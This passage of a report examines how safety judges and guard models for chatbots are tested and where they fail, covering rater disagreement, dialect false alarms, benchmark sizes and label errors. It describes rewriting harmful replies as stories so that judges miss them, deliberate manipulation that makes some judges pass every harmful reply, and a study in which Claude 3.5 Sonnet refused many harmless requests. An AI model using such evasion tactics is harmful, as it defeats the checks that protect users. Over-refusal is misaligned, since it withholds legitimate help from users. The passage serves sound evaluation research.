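NCMEC gave OpenAI access to real examples for training and testing, whereas the NNSA gave Anthropic something closer to a written policy with a few examples attached. In both cases, outsiders have to rely on what the company and its partner choose to publish. An organisation that uses OpenAI's classifier can count how many flags its reviewers confirm, but it can't assemble a set of abusive images to measure recall. As a result, it would have had little chance of discovering the difference between racial groups without the model card.

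ROOST notes that a few companies make the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. NCMEC's past cases therefore probably overrepresent the services and kinds of material that existing tools already cover. A new classifier trained on those cases could miss the same material the old tools miss, much as a text judge misses what its labelling filter missed, and a test drawn from the same cases would not reveal the problem.

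OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks in its model card, and ROOST has begun research into the accuracy of existing tools, led by its scientific fellow, Rebecca Portnoff. Developers could send their classifiers to the authorised organisation, which would run them on its own images and publish only the scores. Government laboratories could test language-model judges on secret questions in the same way. A single collection would not be enough, though. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on the British police database to perform differently from OpenAI's, so a good score on American cases might not predict how well a classifier would do on British ones.

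## What counts as an inappropriate output when people disagree?

Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't produce child abuse material or help build a nuclear weapon, so it's fairly clear what a judge should flag on those subjects. People disagree much more about insults, sexual jokes, politics and medical advice. A judge's measured accuracy on these subjects depends on whose verdicts the test uses, and collecting more examples doesn't settle whose verdicts to use.

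### One reply in three settings

Some content is illegal or plainly dangerous wherever it appears. Other content is lawful but breaks a particular platform's policy, such as nudity on a site that bans it. Content can also be inappropriate only for a certain user or setting, like a sexual joke from a children's tutor, and a judge needs information about who is reading to recognise it.

Suppose a chatbot states the dose at which a common sleeping pill becomes dangerous. This is useful in a reference tool for nurses, where leaving it out could harm a patient. It is out of place in a maths tutor for ten-year-olds, and it could contribute to a death if the user has just described feeling suicidal. A judge that receives only the reply must give the same verdict each time, so it will be wrong in at least one setting.

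*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models take such differences into account. It paired 1,507 instructions with profiles of users for whom an answer would be harmful, then paired some of the same instructions with the profile of a healthy adult with no criminal record. Llama Guard 3 rejected 5.8% of the harmful pairs and 5.6% of the harmless ones, so it apparently ignored the profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 63.8% of the harmful pairs and 30.5% of the harmless ones, so it did use the profile but also refused many harmless requests.

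Some of these labels are debatable. For example, the benchmark treats a request for the best way to start a fire quickly as harmful if the user has a conviction for arson, but that user may be asking because they want to go camping.

Models can do better when given the context of a request. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues) found that context significantly changed people's safety judgements. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *case bench* page, the test places each of 450 requests in a safe and an unsafe context, and about 21 people rated each of the 900 combinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the majority judgement about 89% of the time.

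The safety of even ordinary advice may depend on the user's circumstances. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) had OpenAI's o3 score replies to health and finance questions from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The same replies scored about 5 without information about the user and about 3 when o3 also read a highly vulnerable user's profile. The study did not check these scores against human ratings, so o3 may simply mark down any reply when it reads that the user is vulnerable.

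### How much do people agree?

The most thorough measurement comes from Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*. They recruited 123 Americans from a range of age and racial groups to rate 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. After they removed 19 raters for careless work, 104 remained, each of whom had rated every conversation. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as an unsafe rating. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

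In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe". The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so part of the disagreement probably reflects a difference between company policy and public opinion. A judge that reproduced the crowd's majority perfectly would match the experts' labels on only 66% of conversations.

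Most datasets have far fewer raters. For the WildGuard test set, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, had three people label each of 1,725 prompt-reply pairs. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the observed agreement between pairs of raters and C is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.72 for whether the reply was a refusal, 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether the reply was harmful. If half the replies were harmful, C would be 0.5 and a kappa of 0.50 would mean that two raters agreed 75% of the time.

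GPT-4 had similar difficulties. In a check of 500 training items, it matched the human majority on 95% of refusal labels, 92% of prompt labels and 82% of reply labels.

Asking a narrower question seems to reduce disagreement. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, six people decided whether each reply committed one specified violation. Kappa between the people and the model judge was 0.71, about the same as among the people. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, kappa between GPT-4o and 18 bilingual annotators was 0.64. *IndicSafe* attributes many of the differences to borderline cases, but giving partial credit for near misses raised kappa only to 0.67.

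### What a majority label hides

In a test set with majority labels, a two-to-one vote counts the same as a unanimous one. Rao and colleagues kept items with two-to-one votes but dropped those on which no two raters agreed, which was possible because raters could answer "unsure".

Majority labels can also hide a minority's objection. Suppose all 23 Black raters in DICES considered a reply demeaning and the other 81 raters saw no problem. The label would be "safe", with 78% of the vote.

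Split opinions also limit the accuracy a judge can meaningfully show. Suppose 40% of people consider a text unsafe. The majority of a random panel of three will label it unsafe with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%. A judge that always gave the majority view of the wider public would be marked wrong on about 35% of such texts. If these texts made up a fifth of the test and the rest were clear, that judge would score about 93%. A judge that scored 97% would have been lucky or would have learned the habits of the people who labelled the test.

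An average rating can hide disagreement. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of an angry Reddit comment about laws governing women's bodies. Four men rated its offensiveness 2, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, although one woman found the comment very offensive and two found it completely harmless.

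### Whose opinions do model judges reproduce?

Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 open models with groups of human raters on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They measured how far the ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The men's ratings above become the women's if two of them drop by one point and one rises by two, a total of four points across four raters, or one point on average. Dividing this average by 4, the largest possible move, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score of 0.75.

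When not told whom to represent, the models generally gave ratings closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Among instruction-tuned models, which companies train further to follow requests, the average similarity was 0.047 higher for White raters than for Black raters. The gap is small, about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale, but a developer who used such a model as a neutral annotator would build that gap into the labels.

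Telling a model to answer as a member of a group can make its ratings less like that group's. When instruction-tuned models were asked to rate offensiveness as a Black rater would, their similarity to real Black raters fell by 0.074. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 above the average for everyone, while the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost average, yet asking for a woman's view raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models seem to have applied a stereotype that some groups take offence easily.

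Changing the judge model can also change which outputs count as inappropriate. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with one another, especially on cultural sensitivity.

### False alarms about dialects and minority groups

Some disputed flags are mistakes. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried several ways to make a language model less toxic, then had people check the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75. After the strongest interventions, people judged most of these texts non-toxic. For one model trained on heavily filtered text, 30.2% of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". OpenAI's early filter made a similar mistake with the words "black women".

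Welbl and colleagues also had the models continue tweets in African American English and in English associated with White Americans. For the heavily filtered model, Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the African American English tweets and 14% of the others. Human raters found little toxicity in either set of continuations, with average scores of 0.02 and 0.04 out of 1.

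*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found related problems in newer models, the reward models that score replies during a chatbot's training. These models predicted human preferences about 4% less accurately for African American Language than for mainstream English, and often gave it lower scores.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested recent guard models on hateful and harmless cases in 11 languages. The harmless cases resembled hate speech, and included people condemning a hateful statement they had quoted. The hateful cases contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table gives error rates for two of the models.

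| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B, hate missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 63.0% | 5.0% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

These judges raise the fewest false alarms in Hindi, but they miss far more hate in Hindi than in English, so false alarms alone don't show how well they work for Hindi speakers. PolyGuard flags more harmless texts in Arabic than in any other language, and it also misses a good deal of hate in Arabic.

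These rates may overstate the problem in normal use, because the developers built both guard models to assess requests to chatbots, not hateful statements. Sabadin and colleagues run or advise a company that detects harmful behaviour in conversations, so they have an interest in showing that existing judges rely on vocabulary. But they used public test cases and released their code, so the results are easy to check.

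The French results show how a dispute about values can look like a technical error. French annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful. A language-model judge working in French that flagged the same cases would be scored as inaccurate, even though it agreed with most of the native speakers.

### Who should set the standard?

Every service could use a common standard, which would make judges easier to compare and let users know what to expect. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others have already helped write a shared list of 13 hazard categories for the industry group MLCommons. But agreeing on categories is easier than agreeing on verdicts. Alloula and colleagues note that a request about alcohol may be unacceptable in many Arabic-speaking countries and ordinary elsewhere,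 so a single rule would impose one society's values on another. Supporters can reply that the standard need only cover the worst content, on which countries mostly agree. This is a good answer, but it leaves most disputed cases unresolved.

Each platform could instead write its own policy, since it knows whether it serves children, nurses or crime novelists. But a judge may not follow the policy even when it is given one. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges altered policies, including one that made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. On prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed over 15%. They did more than twice as well when the researchers removed every reference to safety and asked them to sort the same texts into classes 1 and 2. The judges could evidently follow the new rules better than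 they did at first, so better training or prompting might fix much of the problem.

The political objection to platform policies is that a dominant company's rules bind millions of people who had no say in them, and a better judge would not resolve it. Users who dislike the rules can leave a small forum more easily than a service that all their friends use. Publishing the policy and allowing appeals would help, though the company would still make the final decision.

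Aroyo and colleagues prefer to keep the range of opinion instead of reducing it to one correct label. A judge built on this idea might estimate that 35% of adults would object to a reply. The service still has to show or block the reply, but it could choose its own cut-off. A children's tutor might block any reply that at least 10% of parents would object to, while a fiction site might tolerate objections from half its readers.

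Collecting such opinions takes a lot of time. Aroyo and colleagues kept 36,400 ratings, which at the median of two minutes per conversation took about 1,200 hours and covered only 350 conversations. Results from Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that models can't yet replace the missing raters. A faithful report of opinion would also include prejudice, such as a widespread belief that a minority's dialect sounds rude.

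It would probably work best for platforms to share a common rule for illegal and plainly dangerous content, and for each to publish its own policy for everything else. Platforms could then use large panels of raters only for the parts of their policy that people dispute.

### What more examples could fix

More examples would reduce some of these errors. Sabadin and colleagues cite an earlier test in which four models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs right, meaning insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly way. This is probably because the models had seen plenty of harmless swearing in training but few reclaimed slurs. More hateful texts in Arabic and romanised Hindi should likewise help judges catch more hate in those languages.

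Adding only harmful examples could make the false alarms worse. If thousands of new abusive texts mention gay people, a judge trained on them could become even more likely to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. The training data also needs harmless texts that use the same words, preferably labelled by people who know the dialect in which they are written. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

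Suppose that 60% of people would allow a crude joke about religion on a forum for teenagers and 40% would remove it. Another 10,000 ratings would measure that split more precisely, and a judge could learn to predict the split for similar jokes. The forum's owners would still have to decide whether objections from 40% of people are enough to remove the joke.

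## How are safety judges tested, and where do they fail?

After a forum's owners decide which jokes to remove, someone has to test whether the judge follows that decision. The test requires harmful examples, even if the developer trained the judge without any.

### How many examples does a test need?

If a judge misses a share m of all harmful texts, its chance of catching all n independent harmful texts in a test is (1 − m)^n. When it catches them all, the 95% upper bound on m is the value that solves (1 − m)^n = 0.05. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

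| Harmful items tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

SimpleSafetyTests, a popular benchmark, has 100 prompts, all harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports perfect scores on it for three guard models, including the paper's own two. Any of the three could still have a true miss rate of about 3% on such prompts. A single miss raises the possible rate further, so a judge that misses one harmful text out of 50 could have a true miss rate of about 9%.

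The items must also be independent. A developer could reach 3,000 by rewording 30 requests a hundred times each, but a judge that catches one version will probably catch most of the others, so the test would provide much less evidence than one with 3,000 independent requests.

The bound holds only for harms like those in the test. Testing a judge on 3,000 requests for help with weapons gives no bound for grooming, and a developer who wanted a bound of 0.1% for each of 11 kinds of harm would need 33,000 harmful items. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, but this is seldom a problem because harmless text is easy to collect.

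### The same harm in another style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and HarmBench's judge. HarmBench is a benchmark of harmful requests. The test used 50 harmful and 50 safe replies from a public set, labelled by majority vote of three people. Another language model then rewrote each reply as a bullet list, a news report or a story. New human labels for the rewritten replies matched the old ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting changed the style but rarely changed whether people judged a reply harmful.

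| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, as a story | False alarms, original | False alarms, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |

HarmBench's judge missed three times as many harmful replies when they read like stories, and twice as many when they read like news. Bullet points made little difference to any of the judges.

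With replies written as stories, every judge except Llama Guard 3 missed more harmful replies and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. Raising the threshold would have had the same effect, so the story style apparently lowered the scores of both harmful and harmless replies. A threshold set on ordinary chatbot replies may therefore be wrong for a fiction-writing tool.

The test used only 50 replies of each kind, so each reply is worth two percentage points. WildGuard's five extra misses could be partly chance, but the 12 extra misses by HarmBench's judge are harder to explain that way. ShieldGemma's baseline may be poor partly because Google designed it for only four categories of harm.

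Eiras and colleagues also found that someone who deliberately manipulates a text can make some judges pass every harmful reply.

### Apologies and other irrelevant cues

Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a request, so an apology is a good clue that a reply is safe. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) investigated what happens when an unsafe reply contains an apology. In one of their examples, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The chatbot apologises and says it cannot respond, but then writes the tweets.

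Researchers asked 11 general models which of two replies was safer, or whether they were equally safe. The replies answered 576 prompts about misinformation, child abuse, toxicity, sexual content and self-harm. The researchers also tested five changes that should not affect safety: an apology, a fake source, a closing offer of further help, a longer wording with the same meaning, and a swap in the order of the two replies.

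In one test, a judge compared each reply with a copy that began with an apology. The score is the percentage of verdicts for the copy minus the percentage for the original, so an unbiased judge scores 0. A second, more realistic test used replies from two different chatbots and measured how much a change shifted one chatbot's share of wins. In tests of order, a positive number means the judge favoured the reply it read first.

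| Judge | Apology, identical replies | Apology, two chatbots | Order, two chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic copy safer. The effect shrank when the two replies really differed, but a 15-point shift could still easily decide which of two chatbots a company considers safer. In the realistic test, the order of the replies mattered more than the apology for most judges, shifting Claude 3 Haiku's results by 29 points. The other three changes mattered less. A fake source tended to count against a reply, and length hardly mattered, although people often suspect that model judges favour long answers.

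Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. The judges here matched the human majority 62% to 71% of the time. Larger models generally matched it more often than smaller ones, but they were not consistently more robust.

A judge could agree with people about which reply is safer without assessing harm at all. Suppose the safer reply opens with an apology in 80 of 100 pairs, and the less safe reply never does. A judge that picks the apologetic reply, and guesses in the other 20 pairs, will agree with people about 90% of the time.

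Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested panels of judges that decide by majority vote. The best panel, made up of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, was much less sensitive to irrelevant changes than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the replies still affected its decisions. Voting cancels biases only when they point in different directions. In the test with identical replies, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet both strongly favoured apologies, so together they could outvote Command R Plus. The researchers had also chosen the panel's members by their results on the same data, which probably makes the panel look slightly better than it is.

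Order bias does not affect a moderation judge that assesses one reply at a time. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but a developer can repeat the apology test on a current judge in an hour by adding an apology to some harmful replies and counting how many verdicts change.

### Finance, law and other unfamiliar ground

Most benchmarks focus on familiar subjects such as violence and hate. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models and services in eight domains, from social media to computer code. (The benchmark is unrelated to the guard model PolyGuard.) They gathered more than 150 real policies from companies, regulators and professional bodies, and had GPT-4o extract over 1,000 rules from them. Models with little safety training then wrote texts that broke each rule, along with harmless texts on the same topics. The table gives F1 scores out of 100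 for some of the judges.

| Judge | Messaging | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46.7 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| OpenAI's multimodal filter | 22.0 | 16.6 | 8.9 | 0.3 | 59.1 |

About half the texts break a rule, so a judge that flagged every text would score 67. Many scores in the table are lower.

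Kang and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 1B has a higher average score than the eight-billion-parameter version, 48.5 against 42.3, and conclude that larger guard models aren't always better. The conclusion may be true, but these scores are poor evidence for it. The smaller model's F1 and recall imply a precision of about 50% in messaging, finance and cybersecurity, which is what random guessing would achieve on a test where half the texts are harmful.

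Most judges missed more harmful content than they wrongly flagged. On social media, average precision was 70% and average recall only 48%, which Kang and colleagues interpret as a tendency to avoid false alarms. Some misses occur because a judge has no category for the harm. OpenAI's older text filter, for example, has no category for financial crime and scored zero on finance. Coverage has improved over time, with average F1 on Instagram's rules rising from 29 for the first Llama Guard to 61 for the fourth. But the fourth version was slightly worse than the third on hate speech, so a company that upgrades its judge should repeat its old tests as well as run new ones.

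Choi and colleagues found similar gaps with ExpGuard's test, which covers finance, medicine and law. On prompts, WildGuard's F1 score ranged from 81 to 88 out of 100 across the three fields, and Llama Guard 3's ranged from 67 to 74. OpenAI's moderation service scored 1 or less in all three.

General models may handle unusual tasks better than specialised judges do. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 general models with five kinds of prompt. The tasks ranged from spotting illegal advice to deciding whether a reply would harm a company's brand. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.96 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Five specialised judges all scored lower on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a small general model, although one of them, Granite Guardian, beat Qwen on four of the six tasks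 Granite Guardian was designed for. Asking a model to review its own verdict usually made the result worse.

The 0.96 deserves some caution because it is the best result from 36 combinations of model and prompt tested on the same 534 items, and one person labelled all the items. Only 34 items concerned jailbreaks, and about half of those would have been successful attacks. A judge that caught all 17 could still have a true miss rate of 16%.

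### How current guard models compare

Artificial Analysis, a testing company, partnered with NVIDIA to compare current judges, including NVIDIA's own guard models, in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026). It ran every judge on the same 7,232 prompts from WildGuard's test set, ToxicChat and XSTest, and averaged each judge's F1 scores on the three datasets. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones.

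Artificial Analysis concludes that no single judge is best for every use. A clinical tool needs high recall even if that means more false alarms, while a social platform may prefer to let a few bad messages through. The comparison covers only users' prompts, so it doesn't measure how well the judges catch harmful replies. The three test sets have also been public since 2024 or earlier, so developers have had plenty of time to tune their judges to them.

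On 4 August 2026, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter guard model. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, a developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence, and the model returns a score. The F1 scores below are for users' prompts and come from the model card, Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0*.

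| Judge | WildGuard's test | ToxicChat | OpenAI's 2022 dataset | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 88.1 | 84.1 | 81.4 | 99.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.3 | 79.8 | 84.0 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.2 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 99.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 4B | 84.4 | 72.2 | 74.7 | 96.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 74.3 | 51.0 | 73.9 | 97.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 46.0 | 62.4 | 78.6 | 50.2 |

Shieldstral and the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b both score 84.9 across all of Mistral's text benchmarks. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports 84.0 for Qwen3Guard-8B and 83.3 for Nemotron, so the top four models are within two points of one another.

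HaloGuard's developers report even higher scores for their own 4B model on three of these four tests, including 96.2 on WildGuard's test. But scores from different developers are not always comparable. HaloGuard's developers report a score of 68.9 for Qwen3Guard-8B on ToxicChat, while Mistral reports 75.6 for the same model. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", and Mistral calculated the score twice, counting such texts first as unsafe and then as safe, and averaged the results. A different way of counting them probably explains most of the 6.7-point gap, which is larger than the spread among the top four models in Mistral's results.

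In a more revealing experiment from the *Shieldstral* technical report, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the model on harm categories they had drawn up separately from the training categories.

| Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None for safety | 0% | 0% |
| Public safety data | 90.8% | 46.0% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% |
| Final mixture of models | 92.0% | 85.7% |

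After training on tens of millions of public examples, the model still missed more than half of the violations in these categories. Training on generated examples more than doubled its recall. Part of that gain may come from the model's familiarity with the writing style, because the same language models wrote the generated training data and this test. On a second test, written by other models, the final version had an F1 of 91.3, compared with 94.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

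### Tests that reward shared mistakes

Many test labels now come from language models, because human labelling is slower and more expensive. If a judge makes the same mistakes as the model that labelled the test, those mistakes are scored as correct. The same problem arises when a student model is tested on labels from its own filter.

ExpGuard may have benefited from having three language models label both its training data and its test set. Choi and colleagues describe the test set as annotated by experts, but experts reviewed only the 964 finance items. The labels for the other 1,311 items come from the models alone. The experts agreed closely with the models, but they were checking existing labels, which makes agreement more likely than labelling from scratch.

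ExpGuard's F1 on the test's prompts was 93.3, compared with 84.4 for WildGuard. Without the specialised training data, ExpGuard's score fell to 85.3. ExpGuard may have learned a lot about finance, medicine and law from that data. It may also have learned how those three models separate harmful content from safe content, and the test can't distinguish between these two effects.

Some of the labels are debatable. One published example of a harmful prompt is a question about how to do arbitrage betting, which means betting on every outcome at different bookmakers to guarantee a profit. Choi and colleagues note that this isn't always illegal, but many platforms forbid it. A judge that allows the question may simply be applying a different policy.

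Changing the labelling model can change the results. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared labels from a GPT model and a Llama model for the same replies by 16 small chatbots. Agreement was 0.75 on HarmBench and 0.81 on SimpleSafetyTests, and the disagreements were enough to make the chatbots' safety rankings unstable.

Wrong labels also spread when a new benchmark copies items from an old one. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) compared many models' answers and flagged items that the models that did best elsewhere tended to get "wrong". About 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. One reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land suggests that it had seen the test data in training or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. These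 were general benchmarks, but moderation benchmarks could have the same problems.

Developers of guard models often complain about bad labels, and some of these complaints are surely right. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of their judge's apparent failures against their own rules and decided that most of the misses were labelling errors. *GLiGuard* (2026) argues something similar about many of its false alarms, and *CourtGuard* (2026) lists harmful replies that benchmarks had labelled safe.

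A developer who reviews only the items where the judge disagreed with the test's labels can only raise the judge's score. Suppose a judge agrees with 900 of a test's 1,000 labels. Its developer reviews the 100 disagreements, decides that the label was wrong in 60 of them, and reports an accuracy of 96%. If the judge and the label were both wrong on another 50 items, the true accuracy is 91%. To detect such errors, the developer would also have to review a sample of the items where the judge and the label agreed, preferably with reviewers who don't know which verdict came from the judge.

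### A more convincing test

A developer who wanted to know how a judge will perform on a real service could proceed as follows:

1. Collect real harmful and harmless cases from the service and have several people label them under its policy, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Keep the split votes, because disagreement among people limits the score that any judge can reach.
2. Leave whole kinds of harm out of training and calibration, then measure recall on each of them separately. New category names are not enough. In Mistral's test, 10 of the 12 broad groups had a loose counterpart in the training data.
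3. Add harmless text from sources the judge has not met, such as a new language or a new group of users. Detectors that learn from safe text alone can flag most of it.
4. Rewrite the test cases in several styles, have people confirm that the harm is unchanged, and count the verdicts that flip.
5. After launch, have people regularly read a random sample of the messages that the judge did not flag.

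The last step is an audit, sized using the 3/n rule. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 9,000 of the judge's flags as harmful, and the judge has passed 940,000 other messages. If the reviewers read 300 passed messages and find nothing harmful, up to 1% of the passed messages, or 9,400, could still be harmful, and recall could be as low as 49%. If they read 3,000 and find nothing, at most about 940 harmful messages got through, and recall is at least 90%. At 30 seconds a message, the larger audit takes 25 hours.

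An audit of 3,000 messages is practical for measuring harm in general but too small for a rare kind. For example, if the judge correctly flagged 400 messages about self-harm but missed another 940, its recall would be 30%. An audit of 3,000 messages that found no missed cases could not rule this out.

Reviewers can find more misses by checking where they are likely, such as among messages that scored just below the threshold, that a different judge flagged or that users reported. For example, they might read all 2,000 messages just below the threshold and a random one in 300 of the rest. To estimate the total number of misses, they would count each miss in the first group once and each miss in the second as 300. Targeted reading will find more harmful examples for retraining, but reviewers still need the random sample to catch kinds of harm nobody thought to look for.
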